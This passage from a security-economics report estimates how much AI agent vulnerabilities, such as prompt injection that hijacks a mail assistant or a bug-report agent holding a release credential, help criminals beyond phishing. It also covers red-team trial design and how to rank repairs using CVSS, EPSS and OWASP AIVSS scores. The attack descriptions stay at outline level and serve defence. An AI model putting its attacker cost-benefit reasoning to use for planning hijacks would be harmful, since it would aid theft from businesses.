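The main result would be the difference in the share of attacks that reached the goal. Researchers should also record the time and money spent, whether the defenders noticed, and how the team got in. They should count every attack on the vulnerable company, even if the team never used the exploit, because when experienced attackers ignore a free exploit, that is good evidence that they have a better method.

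The answer would probably depend on the company's other defences, so the trial should include at least two levels of security. For example, the flaw might raise the success rate from 60% to 62% at companies with weak logins, and from 5% to 25% at companies with passkeys and fast patching. If nine companies in ten have weak logins, the average uplift is 3.8 points, even though the uplift is 2 points in one group and 20 in the other.

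Such a trial would be expensive but possible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45%, researchers would need about 160 attacks on each kind of company if they treated every attack as independent. If each attack took three people a 40-hour week at $100 an hour, the 320 attacks would cost $3.84 million. METR puts the cost of Hong and colleagues' trial at $1.9 million. Comparing each team's results on the two kinds of company should reduce the number of attacks needed. Using AI systems that can carry out whole network attacks could reduce the cost much further, but the results would then apply mainly to criminals who use such systems.

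A trial's speed matters as well as its cost. METR notes that companies released four new leading models while Hong and colleagues' trial was running. A vendor might likewise replace an agent's model before a red-team trial finishes, so researchers would have to freeze the version they tested and repeat part of the trial on the new one.

Even a well-run trial would miss much of what makes an agent vulnerability attractive or unattractive to criminals. If each attack targeted only one company, the trial could not measure the value of sending the same message to thousands of firms. A variant could give each team 1,000 small simulated companies and add up the money stolen. The teams would also get the exploit for free, so researchers would have to subtract the cost of developing or buying it. The trial would leave out the risk of prison, the need to launder money, and the chance of losing the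 exploit because the vendor noticed the attack. Professionals whose job is to try everything may also use a new method that a criminal who wants to avoid extra work would ignore.

### Which baseline?

The result of any uplift study depends on what the control group is allowed to use. Hong and colleagues' control group had the internet but no chatbots, although most real attackers have had chatbots for years. Their comparison shows how much AI models as a whole have changed what beginners can do, but not what one more model would add, because an attacker without access to that model could use another. Amazon's threshold is designed to measure what a new model adds, since it excludes help from any tool that is already public.

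Critics of comparisons with current tools worry that small increases add up. Suppose a company accepts any new agent feature that raises its expected losses from crime by less than 5%. Ten features that each raise losses by 4.5% would all pass, but together they would raise losses by 55%. Competition between companies can have the same effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the policies of 12 AI companies and found that several measure risk relative to their competitors. It warns that this could weaken standards across the industry, since each company's release becomes part of the next company's baseline.

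A fixed baseline shows the total increase in what attackers can do, but using one can lead researchers to attribute to a new product abilities that attackers already had. An agent vulnerability that opens a mailbox might look like a large advance over what attackers could do in 2020. But if criminals can now open the same mailbox with a rented phishing service, fixing the agent would prevent few thefts. A company that relied only on the old baseline could spend its security budget on fixes that make little difference.

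The two baselines are useful for different decisions. A company deciding whether to repair one flaw or release one feature needs to compare it with what attackers can do now. The company also needs a baseline for judging whether the total risk is tolerable, and that one shouldn't change every time it accepts a little more risk.

For agent vulnerabilities, the company can get such a reference point by estimating what today's attackers would cost it if it used no agents. Kapoor and colleagues' method allows hypothetical baselines like this. Suppose the company would expect to lose $100,000 a year without agents and expects to lose $130,000 with all of them. Its agents then add $30,000 in total, even if each flaw alone adds almost nothing because another flaw gives access to the same files. If better phishing tools later raise these losses to $150,000 without agents and $180,000 with them, the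 company is worse off, but its agents still add only $30,000.

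## How can the uplift be put into numbers?

A company can estimate how much an agent vulnerability helps attackers by calculating what a criminal would earn from each available plan, with and without the flaw. The arithmetic is simple, but nobody has measured some of the most important inputs, such as how many firms breached through the exploit would have been breached through phishing anyway.

Let V be the value of a plan to the attacker after costs, with not attacking worth zero. The attacker gain is then

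gain = max(V_existing, V_agent, V_both, 0) − max(V_existing, 0)

where "max" picks the largest value in the brackets. V_existing is the value of the best plan that uses only existing methods, V_agent the value of a plan that uses only the agent vulnerability, and V_both the value of using the two together.

To find the added harm, the analyst identifies which plan the attacker would choose with the vulnerability and which without it, then subtracts the victims' losses under the second plan from their losses under the first. Attackers choose the most profitable plan, which may not be the most harmful one.

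### A criminal with 10,000 targets

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a criminal can attack 10,000 firms and phishing succeeds at 3% of them. One firm in ten runs an assistant with a known vulnerability, and the exploit succeeds at 20% of those firms. Each success earns the criminal $2,000. The criminal can't see which firms run the assistant, so they have to try the exploit on all of them. Each method costs $5 per firm, and adopting the exploit costs another $20,000.

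| Plan | Victims | Revenue | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing only | 300 | $600,000 | $50,000 | $550,000 |
| Exploit only | 200 | $400,000 | $70,000 | $330,000 |
| Both, if independent | 494 | $988,000 | $120,000 | $868,000 |

"Independent" means that a firm's chance of falling to one method is the same whether or not it falls to the other. Across all 10,000 firms, the exploit succeeds 2% of the time and the other method 3%, so the chance that a firm falls to at least one is 1 − 0.97 × 0.98, or 4.94%.

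The vulnerability is therefore worth $318,000 to the criminal and produces 194 more victims. If each victim loses $10,000, the added harm is $1.94 million. Ignoring phishing and counting only the exploit's own results would give $330,000 and 200 victims, which is nearly right here but would be far off under other assumptions.

| Case | Best plan without the exploit | Best plan with it | Attacker gain | Added victims |
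|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two methods are independent | Phishing, $550,000 | Both, $868,000 | $318,000 | 194 |
| The same firms fall to both | Phishing, $550,000 | Phishing, $550,000 | $0 | 0 |
| The criminal can cash out only 300 victims | Phishing, $550,000 | Phishing, $550,000 | $0 | 0 |
| Secure logins cut phishing success to 0.2% | No attack, $0 | Exploit only, $330,000 | $330,000 | 200 |

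In the second case, phishing would have breached all 200 firms that the exploit can breach, so adding the exploit costs $70,000 and brings in no extra money. In the third, the criminal could breach 494 firms but has the staff or money-laundering capacity to profit from only 300.

With a small change to the third case, the criminal gains without doing any more harm. If the criminal could see which 1,000 firms run the assistant, they could send the exploit only to those and find the other 100 victims by phishing about 3,333 firms. There would still be 300 victims, but the criminal would save about $8,300.

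With secure logins, phishing brings in $40,000 and costs $50,000, so a criminal without the exploit would not attack. If the same firms would otherwise have fallen to both methods, secure logins raise the uplift from zero to $330,000. Yet the firms are safer, because the number of victims falls from 300 to 200. A company that tracked only the uplift could wrongly conclude that security had worsened.

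### Adapting models of AI misuse

Researchers have built quantitative models of crimes in which AI is the attacker's tool, and analysts can adapt parts of them to agent vulnerabilities. An agent vulnerability helps only against organisations that run the agent, so the calculation has to include the share of targets that run it. The baseline also has to include AI-assisted phishing and hacking, whereas the existing models start from attackers who get little or no help from AI.

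*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by the research organisation SaferAI, calculates expected yearly losses by multiplying four factors:

harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

The study applies a general method from a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. It breaks down the chance of success by stage, such as getting in and moving to other computers.

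For one scenario, ransomware against a small firm, nine security experts estimated how AI systems of increasing ability would change each factor. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates by playing the roles of five different experts.

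The researchers combined the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation. They repeatedly picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplied the values. This produced a distribution of possible losses instead of a single figure.

With the best AI of late 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, though no single factor drove the increase in all seven. Expected losses fell for espionage and for ransomware against large firms. This fall is probably partly an artefact, because the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the averages. In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts expected a much larger increase than the language model did, in places by more than a factor of ten. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

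The four factors are still a useful checklist for agent vulnerabilities, because a test of how often the model obeys measures only part of the chance of success. The SaferAI study also separates attacks in which the attacker can try several techniques from those in which they can try only one. A criminal who attacks many targets can usually send both a phishing email and an exploit, so V_both is available. A spy who fears that one failed attempt will alert the target may have to choose, in which case only V_existing and V_agent are available.

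The study reports most results as ratios to the baseline. The researchers point out that ratios don't work for a new type of attack, because the baseline number of attackers is zero. The uplift formula avoids this problem because it subtracts instead of dividing, and because its baseline is what criminals earn from all their other methods.

### How many more people would try?

An attacker's chance of success usually grows with the time they spend. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* models this with a time-cost curve, which gives the chance of success after each amount of time, and a "willingness to pay" distribution, which describes how much time different attackers will spend. Averaging the curve over the distribution gives the overall chance of success. The table applies this method to an agent exploit, again with invented numbers.

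| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Success without the exploit | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 50% | 2% | 6% |
| 4 weeks | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| 12 weeks | 20% | 30% | 32% |

The average success rate rises from 10% to 15.4%, or 54 more successes in 1,000 attempts. Attackers who give up within four weeks account for 50 of those 54. The most patient attackers gain almost nothing, because they already had a good chance of succeeding.

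The original model concerns beginners who want an AI assistant's help with something dangerous. A red team measures how long it takes to get past the assistant's safeguards, and the model adds that delay to the time-cost curve. For an agent vulnerability, a red team would instead measure how long it takes to hijack the agent and complete the crime. This would be more informative than the usual success rate per attempt because it would show which attackers would give up before succeeding.

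The safety case describes its model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, which is a poor assumption for an exploit that anyone can rent. Such an exploit could attract people who had no profitable method before, and many of them would be bad at using it.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) give the attempts that AI adds their own success rate. They aim to express AI companies' different safety thresholds in a common unit, expected harm. For attacks that use unknown software flaws against well-defended organisations, they assume 2,500 attempts a year, of which 20% succeed and cause $50 million of harm each. They assume that AI adds 125 attempts, mostly by less skilled people, and that only 1% of these succeed. The added harm is then about $60 million a year, compared with $1.25 billion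 if 20% of the added attempts succeeded.

The method can also miss part of the uplift. For phishing, Anterola and colleagues start from 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success. AI adds 16 million attempts that succeed 12% of the time, causing $19.2 billion of extra harm. If AI also raised the success rate of the original 80 million attempts to 12%, that would add another $16 billion, which the calculation leaves out.

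An estimate for an agent exploit should therefore cover both experienced criminals and newcomers. Suppose ten experienced criminals each attack a separate set of 10,000 firms, as in the worked example, and each gains 194 victims from the exploit. Forty newcomers rent the same exploit, each attack another set of 10,000 firms, and succeed against only 5% of the vulnerable assistants. Each newcomer gets 50 victims and makes $30,000. Together the newcomers add 2,000 victims, slightly more than the 1,940 that the experienced criminals add. An analyst who assumed the newcomers had the experienced criminals' 20% success rate would expect them to add 8,000.

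### Which stage becomes cheaper?

An exploit can also make an attack cheaper, and the saving depends on how much the affected stages originally cost. In a Google DeepMind study, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the days of work and direct expenses needed to repeat each stage of 13 famous attacks without AI. The researchers converted the days of work into money at $500,000 per person per year and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

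On average, preparing the attack tools took 36% of the resources, and gathering information about the target took 19%. Delivering the attack took about 8%, and exploiting the weakness took about 10%. If an agent exploit eliminated the resources needed for delivery and exploitation, an attack with these average shares would take only 18% fewer resources. If the attacker also needed no malware or other tools, because the exploit was a paragraph of text, the reduction could reach 54%, minus the resources needed to develop the exploit.

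These shares come from exceptional operations, such as the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme, so they are a poor guide to everyday crime. One case can also dominate the averages. The final stage, in which the attackers carry out their aims, cost an average of $525,000 with the SolarWinds espionage campaign included and $16,500 without it. Cost estimates also cannot replace success rates, because most attackers may fail at a stage that costs little. For example, an attacker might write a phishing email in five minutes and find that almost nobody falls for it.

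Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues suggest tracking the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks as AI improves, much as statisticians track inflation. A vendor could do this for its agent by choosing a fixed set of crimes against a typical customer, such as stealing contracts or getting a false invoice paid, and estimating the cheapest way to commit each one with and without the agent. After a major release, it would repeat the estimates to see which crimes had become cheaper.

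### Which inputs matter most?

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and recalculates the result. The table does this for the criminal with 10,000 targets, starting from the independent case, where the gain is $318,000.

| Input and starting value | Values tried | Attacker gain | How well researchers know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings per success, $2,000 | $500 to $10,000 | $27,000 to $1,870,000 | Poorly, except for ransoms |
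| Firms running the vulnerable agent, 10% | 1% to 30% | $0 to $1,094,000 | Vendors know; outsiders mostly guess |
| Success against those agents, 20% | 2% to 40% | $0 to $706,000 | Partly; most tests stop before the theft |
| Exploit victims that phishing would also catch, 6 of 200 | 0 to 200 | $330,000 to $0 | Hardly at all |
| Victims the criminal can cash out, no limit | 300 to no limit | $0 to $318,000 | Hardly at all |
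| Cost of adopting the exploit, $20,000 | $2,000 to $200,000 | $336,000 to $138,000 | Roughly, from a few prices |
| Cost of sending it to each firm, $5 | $1 to $20 | $358,000 to $168,000 | Fairly well |
| Phishing success, 3% | 0.2% to 10% | $330,000 to $290,000 | Fairly well |

Phishing success seems to matter least only because the analysis assumes that the two methods succeed independently. When the same firms fall to both methods, lowering phishing success from 3% to 0.2% raises the gain from zero to $330,000. Changing one input at a time can't show this effect, so an analyst should repeat the table for at least one case in which both methods work on mostly the same firms.

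It is also easy to underestimate how much the two methods' victims overlap. Suppose only 500 of the 10,000 firms are careless enough to be vulnerable to either method. Phishing succeeds at 60% of those firms and the exploit at 40%, so the averages across all 10,000 are still 3% and 2%. Using both methods now yields 380 victims instead of 494. The exploit adds only 80 of them, and the criminal's gain from it falls from $318,000 to $90,000. Separate studies of phishing and the exploit would miss this difference because the averages are unchanged.

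A Bayesian network can represent such a hidden common cause. It is a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which others, with probabilities attached to each variable. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends these networks for AI-assisted attacks because they can combine different kinds of evidence and be updated as new information arrives. For an agent vulnerability, arrows could run from the firm's general carelessness to both phishing success and exploit success. If a red team found that it could phish most of the firms whose agents it had hijacked, the analyst would raise the estimated overlap and lower the estimated uplift.

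The success rate against agents deserves nearly as much attention. Anterola and colleagues used two methods to estimate how often an AI-assisted attacker would complete a break-in to a company network. Claude Mythos Preview completed six of ten runs in a simulated network, which suggests 60%. Multiplying separate estimates for each stage of the attack gave 8.4%, about a seventh of that. They treat the gap as unresolved. In the worked example, dividing the exploit's success rate by seven would lower it from 20% to 2.9%. The exploit would then no longer cover its costs, and the gain would disappear.

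Uncertainty about several factors also compounds. Suppose each of the four factors in the SaferAI study's formula could plausibly be three times higher or lower than the best guess. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a ratio scale, the product could plausibly be about nine times higher or lower. Better data on one factor would help only a little, because even if that factor were known perfectly, the product could still be off by a factor of almost seven.

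A simulation should also apply the whole formula to each set of random values before averaging the results. Suppose the agent's market share is equally likely to be 0% or 4%, and the criminal learns which before paying for the exploit. At 4%, the gain is $85,200. At 0%, the criminal doesn't buy the exploit, so the gain is zero. The average gain is $42,600, but putting the average share of 2% into the formula would give only $7,600.

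### Are the experts just guessing?

Expert estimates of uplift can be unreliable. In the SaferAI study, one expert put a factor at about a third of its baseline value, apparently overlooking the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Experts whose estimates are far from the group's average should also be less certain and give wider ranges, but the average correlation between distance and width was only 0.38. For one expert it was 0.08, which is close to no relationship.

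Breaking the problem into small questions makes each one easier to answer and lets critics identify which number they dispute. It can also hide a disagreement, because experts may accept every input and still disagree about the total losses. In that case, the formula probably leaves out something that some of them consider important. An analyst should therefore also ask the experts to estimate the total before showing them the formula's result, and investigate any large gap.

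Lohn (2026) points out in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that analysts also don't have to ask for probabilities. They can, for example, calculate a break-even point instead. In the worked example, the exploit costs $70,000 to adopt and send, so to break even it needs 35 victims that phishing would have missed. An expert who can't estimate the overlap might still be confident that at least 35 of the 200 victims would have resisted phishing. That is enough to conclude that the criminal would adopt the exploit, but not to estimate how much they would gain.

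Some estimates are too uncertain to be useful. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford University, recommends using numbers where modelling is possible and structured scenarios where the error bars would be unacceptably large. For now, worldwide losses from agent vulnerabilities probably call for scenarios. Even Anterola and colleagues' baseline for all cybercrime, $500 billion a year, has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Comparing two flaws in the same company's agent is more reliable, because many of the uncertain inputs, such as how often phishing succeeds against that company, are the same for both.

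### When criminals respond to profit

Multiplying the number of attackers by their success rate is misleading if the number of attackers depends on that rate. In the worked example, adding the exploit to phishing is profitable only if the exploit succeeds against more than about 3.6% of vulnerable agents. Suppose 100 criminals face the same costs, each with a separate set of 10,000 firms. At a success rate of 3%, none adopts the exploit, so it adds no victims. At 4%, all have a reason to adopt it, and together they would add about 3,900 victims. A rise from 19% to 20% would add only about 970 more.

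Real criminals differ in their costs and skills, so the number of users would rise more gradually. But a small improvement near the break-even point could still cause far more harm than the same improvement elsewhere. An analyst who extrapolated from today's few attacks would not foresee that extra harm.

Competition among criminals has the opposite effect. If ten criminals send exploits to the same 10,000 firms, multiplying one criminal's victims by ten gives 2,000, although only 1,000 firms run the assistant. If each attempt is independent, the criminals compromise about 890 firms in total. If all ten use the same exploit and it works on the same firms every time, they compromise only 200, and have to share those victims or extort the same firms repeatedly.

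To account for both effects, an analyst can estimate the profit for one criminal, estimate how many others that profit would attract, recalculate the profit with that many competitors, and repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing. This gives estimates of the number of attackers and the number of victims. Few data exist on how many criminals a given profit attracts, so the second step is the weak point.

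### When defenders react

The SaferAI study holds defences constant, which tends to overstate losses if defenders also improve. Anterola and colleagues make the same simplification but test how much it matters. They estimate that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year if anyone could use it. About three quarters of that comes from common crimes such as phishing and simple malware, where they think defensive AI is most mature. Preventing half of the harm from these crimes would reduce the total to $43.1 billion, and preventing all of it would leave about $18 billion. Although they chose the inputs themselves, the test is useful because it shows how much defences would have to improve to change the conclusion.

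The same test applies to the criminal with 10,000 targets. If firms improved their defences enough to halve the exploit's success rate, the gain would drop from $318,000 to $124,000. If the vendor also blocked the exploit after the criminal had sent it to half the firms, the gain would be $52,000. In both cases the criminal would still adopt the exploit. If the criminal could reach only 100 firms a day, a repair within three days would make the exploit not worth adopting, because recovering the $20,000 spent on it would take six days at the original success rate.

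## Which agent vulnerabilities should be fixed first?

After estimating how much an agent vulnerability helps attackers, a security team still has to rank its repair among many others. Most teams do this with tools designed for ordinary software, which has version numbers and patches, but many agent vulnerabilities have neither.

### What the usual tools measure

CVSS, the system used to give EchoLeak a score of 9.3, rates only technical severity. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A machine-learning model updates this estimate daily from data such as published exploit code and past attacks. CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities lists only flaws that attackers have already exploited.

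In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and defer low-risk ones. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, the deadline depends on whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. The shortest deadline is three days, and some flaws can wait until the next major upgrade. The attacker's alternatives don't affect the deadline, even if they could buy a password for $700 that gives the same access.

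### How well does severity predict exploitation?

Attackers exploit few published flaws. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4% of the number published in the same period, although some of the 495 were published earlier.

A flaw's severity helps a little in predicting whether attackers will exploit it. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) calculated that defenders who fixed every flaw with a CVSS severity score of 7 or more would fix 50.7% of all scored flaws and cover 74.6% of those that attackers exploited in the next 30 days. Fixing half of all flaws at random would cover about half of the exploited ones. With the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), defenders could get coverage similar to the 74.6% by fixing only 6% of flaws.

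Jacobs helped create EPSS, so an outside test is useful. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) reconstructed the scores that 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025 had 30 days after publication. They then checked which flaws CISA added to its catalogue in the following 180 days. The top 5% by EPSS score included 16 of the 40 flaws that CISA added, and the top 5% by CVSS score included five. A random 5% would have included about two.

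CVSS did badly partly because so many flaws have the same score. Flaws scored exactly 9.8 took 1,678 of its 1,919 places, and the researchers chose among those by publication date. But no other way of breaking the ties would have found more than nine of the 40. For flaws from early 2026, CVSS found four of 11 and EPSS found three. These numbers are too small to show that either was better.

EPSS also misses many flaws. More than half of the 40 flaws were on neither list. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found that 22.4% of the exploited flaws it examined had no EPSS score before the exploitation became known. Only 19.9% ever scored above 0.5, according to a summary of that study in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026). A newer version of EPSS came out in June 2026. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, it scored 0.633,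 up from 0.514, on a scale where random guessing gets about 0.025 and a perfect model gets 1.

EPSS indirectly reflects attackers' alternatives, because it is trained on which flaws they exploited when they had other options. But attackers may constantly use a flaw against victims they would otherwise have phished, in which case it may add little harm. A high EPSS score is therefore better evidence that a flaw helps attackers than that it adds harm.

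EPSS scores are also weak evidence about which vulnerabilities spies will exploit. Hellsten and colleagues note that vulnerabilities in power substation equipment get very low scores because criminals would struggle to make money from them. Vulnerabilities in an agent that only one ministry uses could score low for the same reason.

### Flaws without a version number

EPSS and CISA's catalogue cover only flaws with a CVE number, the public identifier for a known vulnerability. This works well for a program like Langflow. When CISA added another Langflow flaw to its catalogue in August 2026, ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026) listed the affected versions as 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, so administrators could check their version and update Langflow.

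Customers of a hosted agent usually have no version to check and no patch to install. EchoLeak got a CVE number, but many agent vulnerabilities come from how a company has set up its agent. For example, an assistant that reads strangers' emails may be dangerous only at firms that also let it open confidential files. No product is defective in the usual sense, so perhaps nobody will request a CVE number. Without one, the flaw has no EPSS score and can't enter the catalogue.

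Even a flaw with a CVE number may not get much attention. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST now prioritises flaws that are known to have been exploited and flaws in critical software or software that the federal government uses. It has no schedule for analysing the rest.

CISA's catalogue is also incomplete. VulnCheck runs vulnerable servers to observe attacks, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attackers exploit 61 of the 495 flaws on those servers. CISA had listed only 12 of the 61. The unlisted flaws included two in Langflow that attackers had used to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. Garrity counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products in all, but attackers often use such flaws to run code on an exposed server without having to deceive an agent.

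### Scores designed for agents

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has a scoring system for agents called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current draft in March. The system starts with the flaw's CVSS score and adds points for features of the agent that could make the damage worse:

score = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

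B is the CVSS score. F is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for features such as acting without approval, using powerful tools and keeping long-term memory. T depends on whether anyone has exploited the flaw, and M depends on how good the defences are.

Suppose a mail assistant's flaw has a CVSS score of 6.0 and the ten ratings add up to 4. OWASP sets T at 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw and 0.97 if someone has only demonstrated it. With no effective defences, the score is 7.6 in both cases. A company that ranked flaws by this score would treat a flaw that attackers are using as no more urgent than one that has only been demonstrated.

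OWASP justifies the 0.97 by saying that attacks on agents are often written in plain language and that AI systems can turn a description of a flaw into a working attack. These are good reasons to think an attacker could start quickly, but they don't show that an attacker would want to. Almost all of the 36 attacks that Brodt and colleagues collected were still demonstrations.

The defence factor has a similar problem, because strong defences reduce the score by at most a third, a limit OWASP calls provisional. A defence that stopped 99% of thefts would still leave the assistant with a score of 5.1. The formula also doesn't account for the other methods an attacker could use. OWASP uses "uplift" to mean the severity that the agent's features add.

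If most of a vulnerability's score comes from the agent's features, OWASP advises restricting the agent's tools, memory or freedom to act, because patching the original flaw would achieve little.

CVSS scores for prompt injection in agents vary widely. *SkillVetBench* (2026) scored malicious add-ons for agents and found that those containing prompt injection averaged only 3.57 under CVSS version 4, which counts as low severity. Microsoft gave EchoLeak, a prompt injection attack on a hosted assistant, 9.3. Add-ons and hosted assistants differ, but such a large gap suggests that the score depends heavily on which effects the assessor counts.

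### Rank by marginal uplift

The case for ranking by marginal uplift is that security teams don't have time to fix everything. Suppose a team has 80 hours. It could fix a severe agent flaw, but that would prevent only $10,000 of expected losses, because most of the thieves would use phishing instead. Giving administrators passkeys would take the same time and prevent $60,000. A team that ranked by severity would fix the agent first, and the firm's expected losses would be $50,000 higher.

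Uncertainty in these estimates is a serious problem when two of them are close, but a ranking needs only the right order. Here, the order would change only if the estimate for the agent were six times too low. An error that large is possible, since Anterola and colleagues estimated the same success rate with two methods and got answers that differed by a factor of seven. So a team should treat repairs whose estimates differ only several-fold as tied and do the cheaper one first.

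A harder objection is that uplift may be low today but rise once attackers' other routes close. If the firm gives everyone passkeys first, fixing the agent vulnerability may then become urgent.

The team can estimate the uplift twice, once with today's defences and once with those it expects to have by the time it could finish the repair. If passkeys will arrive in six months and restricting the agent will take five, the work has to start next month. A low estimate can therefore justify postponing a repair to a particular date, but never dropping it from the list. The team also needs a joint estimate for flaws that give access to the same files.

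### Wait for signs of exploitation

Good evidence supports waiting to fix new flaws in ordinary software. The number of newly published flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months, but attackers exploited only about 200 within a month of publication, much the same as in Garrity's figures for 2024 and 2025. The model of the work-averse attacker also predicts that criminals will leave most new flaws alone while their old exploits are still profitable. A team that repairs every agent flaw immediately will waste most of its effort.

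But the signs may come too late. In Garrity's data, attackers began exploiting 23% of the newly exploited flaws on or before the day of publication. Martinuz and Ceravolo excluded 92 flaws from their 2025 test because CISA had already listed them by day 30. That is more than twice as many as CISA added over the next 180 days. Particle.news' *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow RCE to KEV, Sets April 8 Deadline* reports that attackers exploited one Langflow flaw within about 20 hours of its announcement, before anyone had published a demonstration.

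These are all conventional flaws, and criminals already know how to make money from them. Attacks on agents may therefore start more slowly, but they are also harder to detect.

Whether to wait should depend on how quickly someone would notice the attacks and how long the repair would take. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 10% chance that attacks will begin this year. They would cost $5,000 a day, and the repair costs $40,000 whenever the firm does it. If the firm would notice within 30 days and finish the repair in five, waiting has an expected cost of

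0.10 × (35 × $5,000 + $40,000) = $21,500

which is less than repairing the flaw now. If the repair takes 150 days, about as long as Microsoft needed for EchoLeak, the expected cost of waiting rises to $94,000. Starting immediately would cost about $55,000, including some $15,000 for attacks that begin during the repair. Waiting is therefore reasonable for a flaw that the vendor monitors closely and can block overnight. It is a bad plan for a firm that keeps no record of what its agent reads.

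### Fix early

People who favour early repair point out that companies are deciding now which mail, files and tools their agents can use. Employees will build their work around those permissions, which will make removing them later much more expensive. Attackers could also change their behaviour suddenly. In the example of the criminal with 10,000 targets, raising the exploit's success rate from 3% to 4% made it profitable.

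But early repairs can be wasted. A filter that blocks one malicious message may not stop a reworded version. A new model may also resist the attack without the repair, although some upgrades make an agent easier to attack.

This objection is strong against early work on particular messages but weak against early limits on permissions. An agent that can't open confidential files while it reads a stranger's email can't leak them in that session, whatever the email says and whichever model the agent uses. Such limits make the agent less useful, so a decision to add them has to take into account the work that employees can no longer give the agent.

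It is probably best to restrict an agent's permissions before it goes into use, when this is easiest, and to rank the remaining repairs by how much each vulnerability would help attackers beyond the methods they already have. Waiting makes sense only where both detection and repair would be fast.

### A procedure in five steps

1. **Name the attacker.** A criminal who attacks in bulk, a criminal interested in one rich firm and a spy need separate estimates.
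2. **Name the attacker's best existing method against this target.** An attack that needs no click is not automatically an improvement. The security company Rapid7 found that 62% of the vulnerabilities attackers exploited in the second quarter of 2026 required no action by a user and no stolen login.
3. **Estimate end-to-end success.** The estimate should cover every stage up to the attacker's goal, with the firm's actual permissions and filters in place.
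4. **Check whether the exploit adds targets.** If the same firms would fall to phishing anyway, most of its victims are not additional.
5. **Set a date for review.** Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that half of the flaws that attackers eventually exploit see a first attack within 139 days of publication. In Garrity's more recent data, the median delay was 80 days, so a first review after two months is safer than one after six. The team should also repeat the estimate whenever the agent gets a new model or tool, or the firm closes another route.

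An estimate can go out of date within weeks. Martinuz and Ceravolo describe a flaw whose EPSS score rose from 3.5% a week after publication to 63.8% by day 30. CISA listed it less than two months later.

### Two flaws at one company

Suppose a software company has two agents. One is a hosted mail assistant with a flaw like EchoLeak, which has a severity score of 9.3. The other sorts bug reports from the public and holds the credential for releasing new versions of the company's product. Attackers exploited a similar setup at Cline. The company set up the second agent itself, so that agent's weakness has no CVE number or score. The figures below are invented.

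| Step | Mail assistant | Bug-report agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Criminal who steals files for extortion | Criminal who wants to put malware in the product |
| Best existing method | Phishing or a bought account: 6% chance of a theft this year | Stealing the credential from staff who use security keys: 0.5% |
| End-to-end success of the exploit | 3% this year | 4% this year |
| Does it add targets? | Mostly not; phishing would cause two of the three points anyway | Yes; nearly all four points are additional |
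| Loss if it happens | $300,000 | $2 million |
| Added harm | $3,000 a year | About $80,000 a year |
| Work to repair | 60 hours to keep outside mail away from the assistant | 8 hours to remove the credential |
| Review | When all staff get passkeys, in six months | When anyone changes the agent's permissions |

Judged by added harm, the bug-report agent should be fixed before the mail assistant. An hour's work prevents $10,000 of yearly losses at the bug-report agent, compared with $50 at the mail assistant, so the order would hold even if the first figure were 100 times too high. A severity list would instead put the mail assistant at the top and leave out the bug-report agent.

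When the passkeys arrive, the chance of a theft by existing methods might fall from 6% to 1%. The assistant's flaw would then add its full three percentage points to the chance of a theft, or $9,000 a year in expected losses, and fixing it might be worth 60 hours of work.

The assistant's vendor should give the flaw a higher priority than its customer does. If the flaw adds $3,000 a year in harm for each of 10,000 customers, it costs them $30 million a year in total, and the vendor can fix it for all of them at once. A customer can reasonably work on other problems first and still press the vendor to make this flaw a high priority.

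### Signs that should raise an estimate

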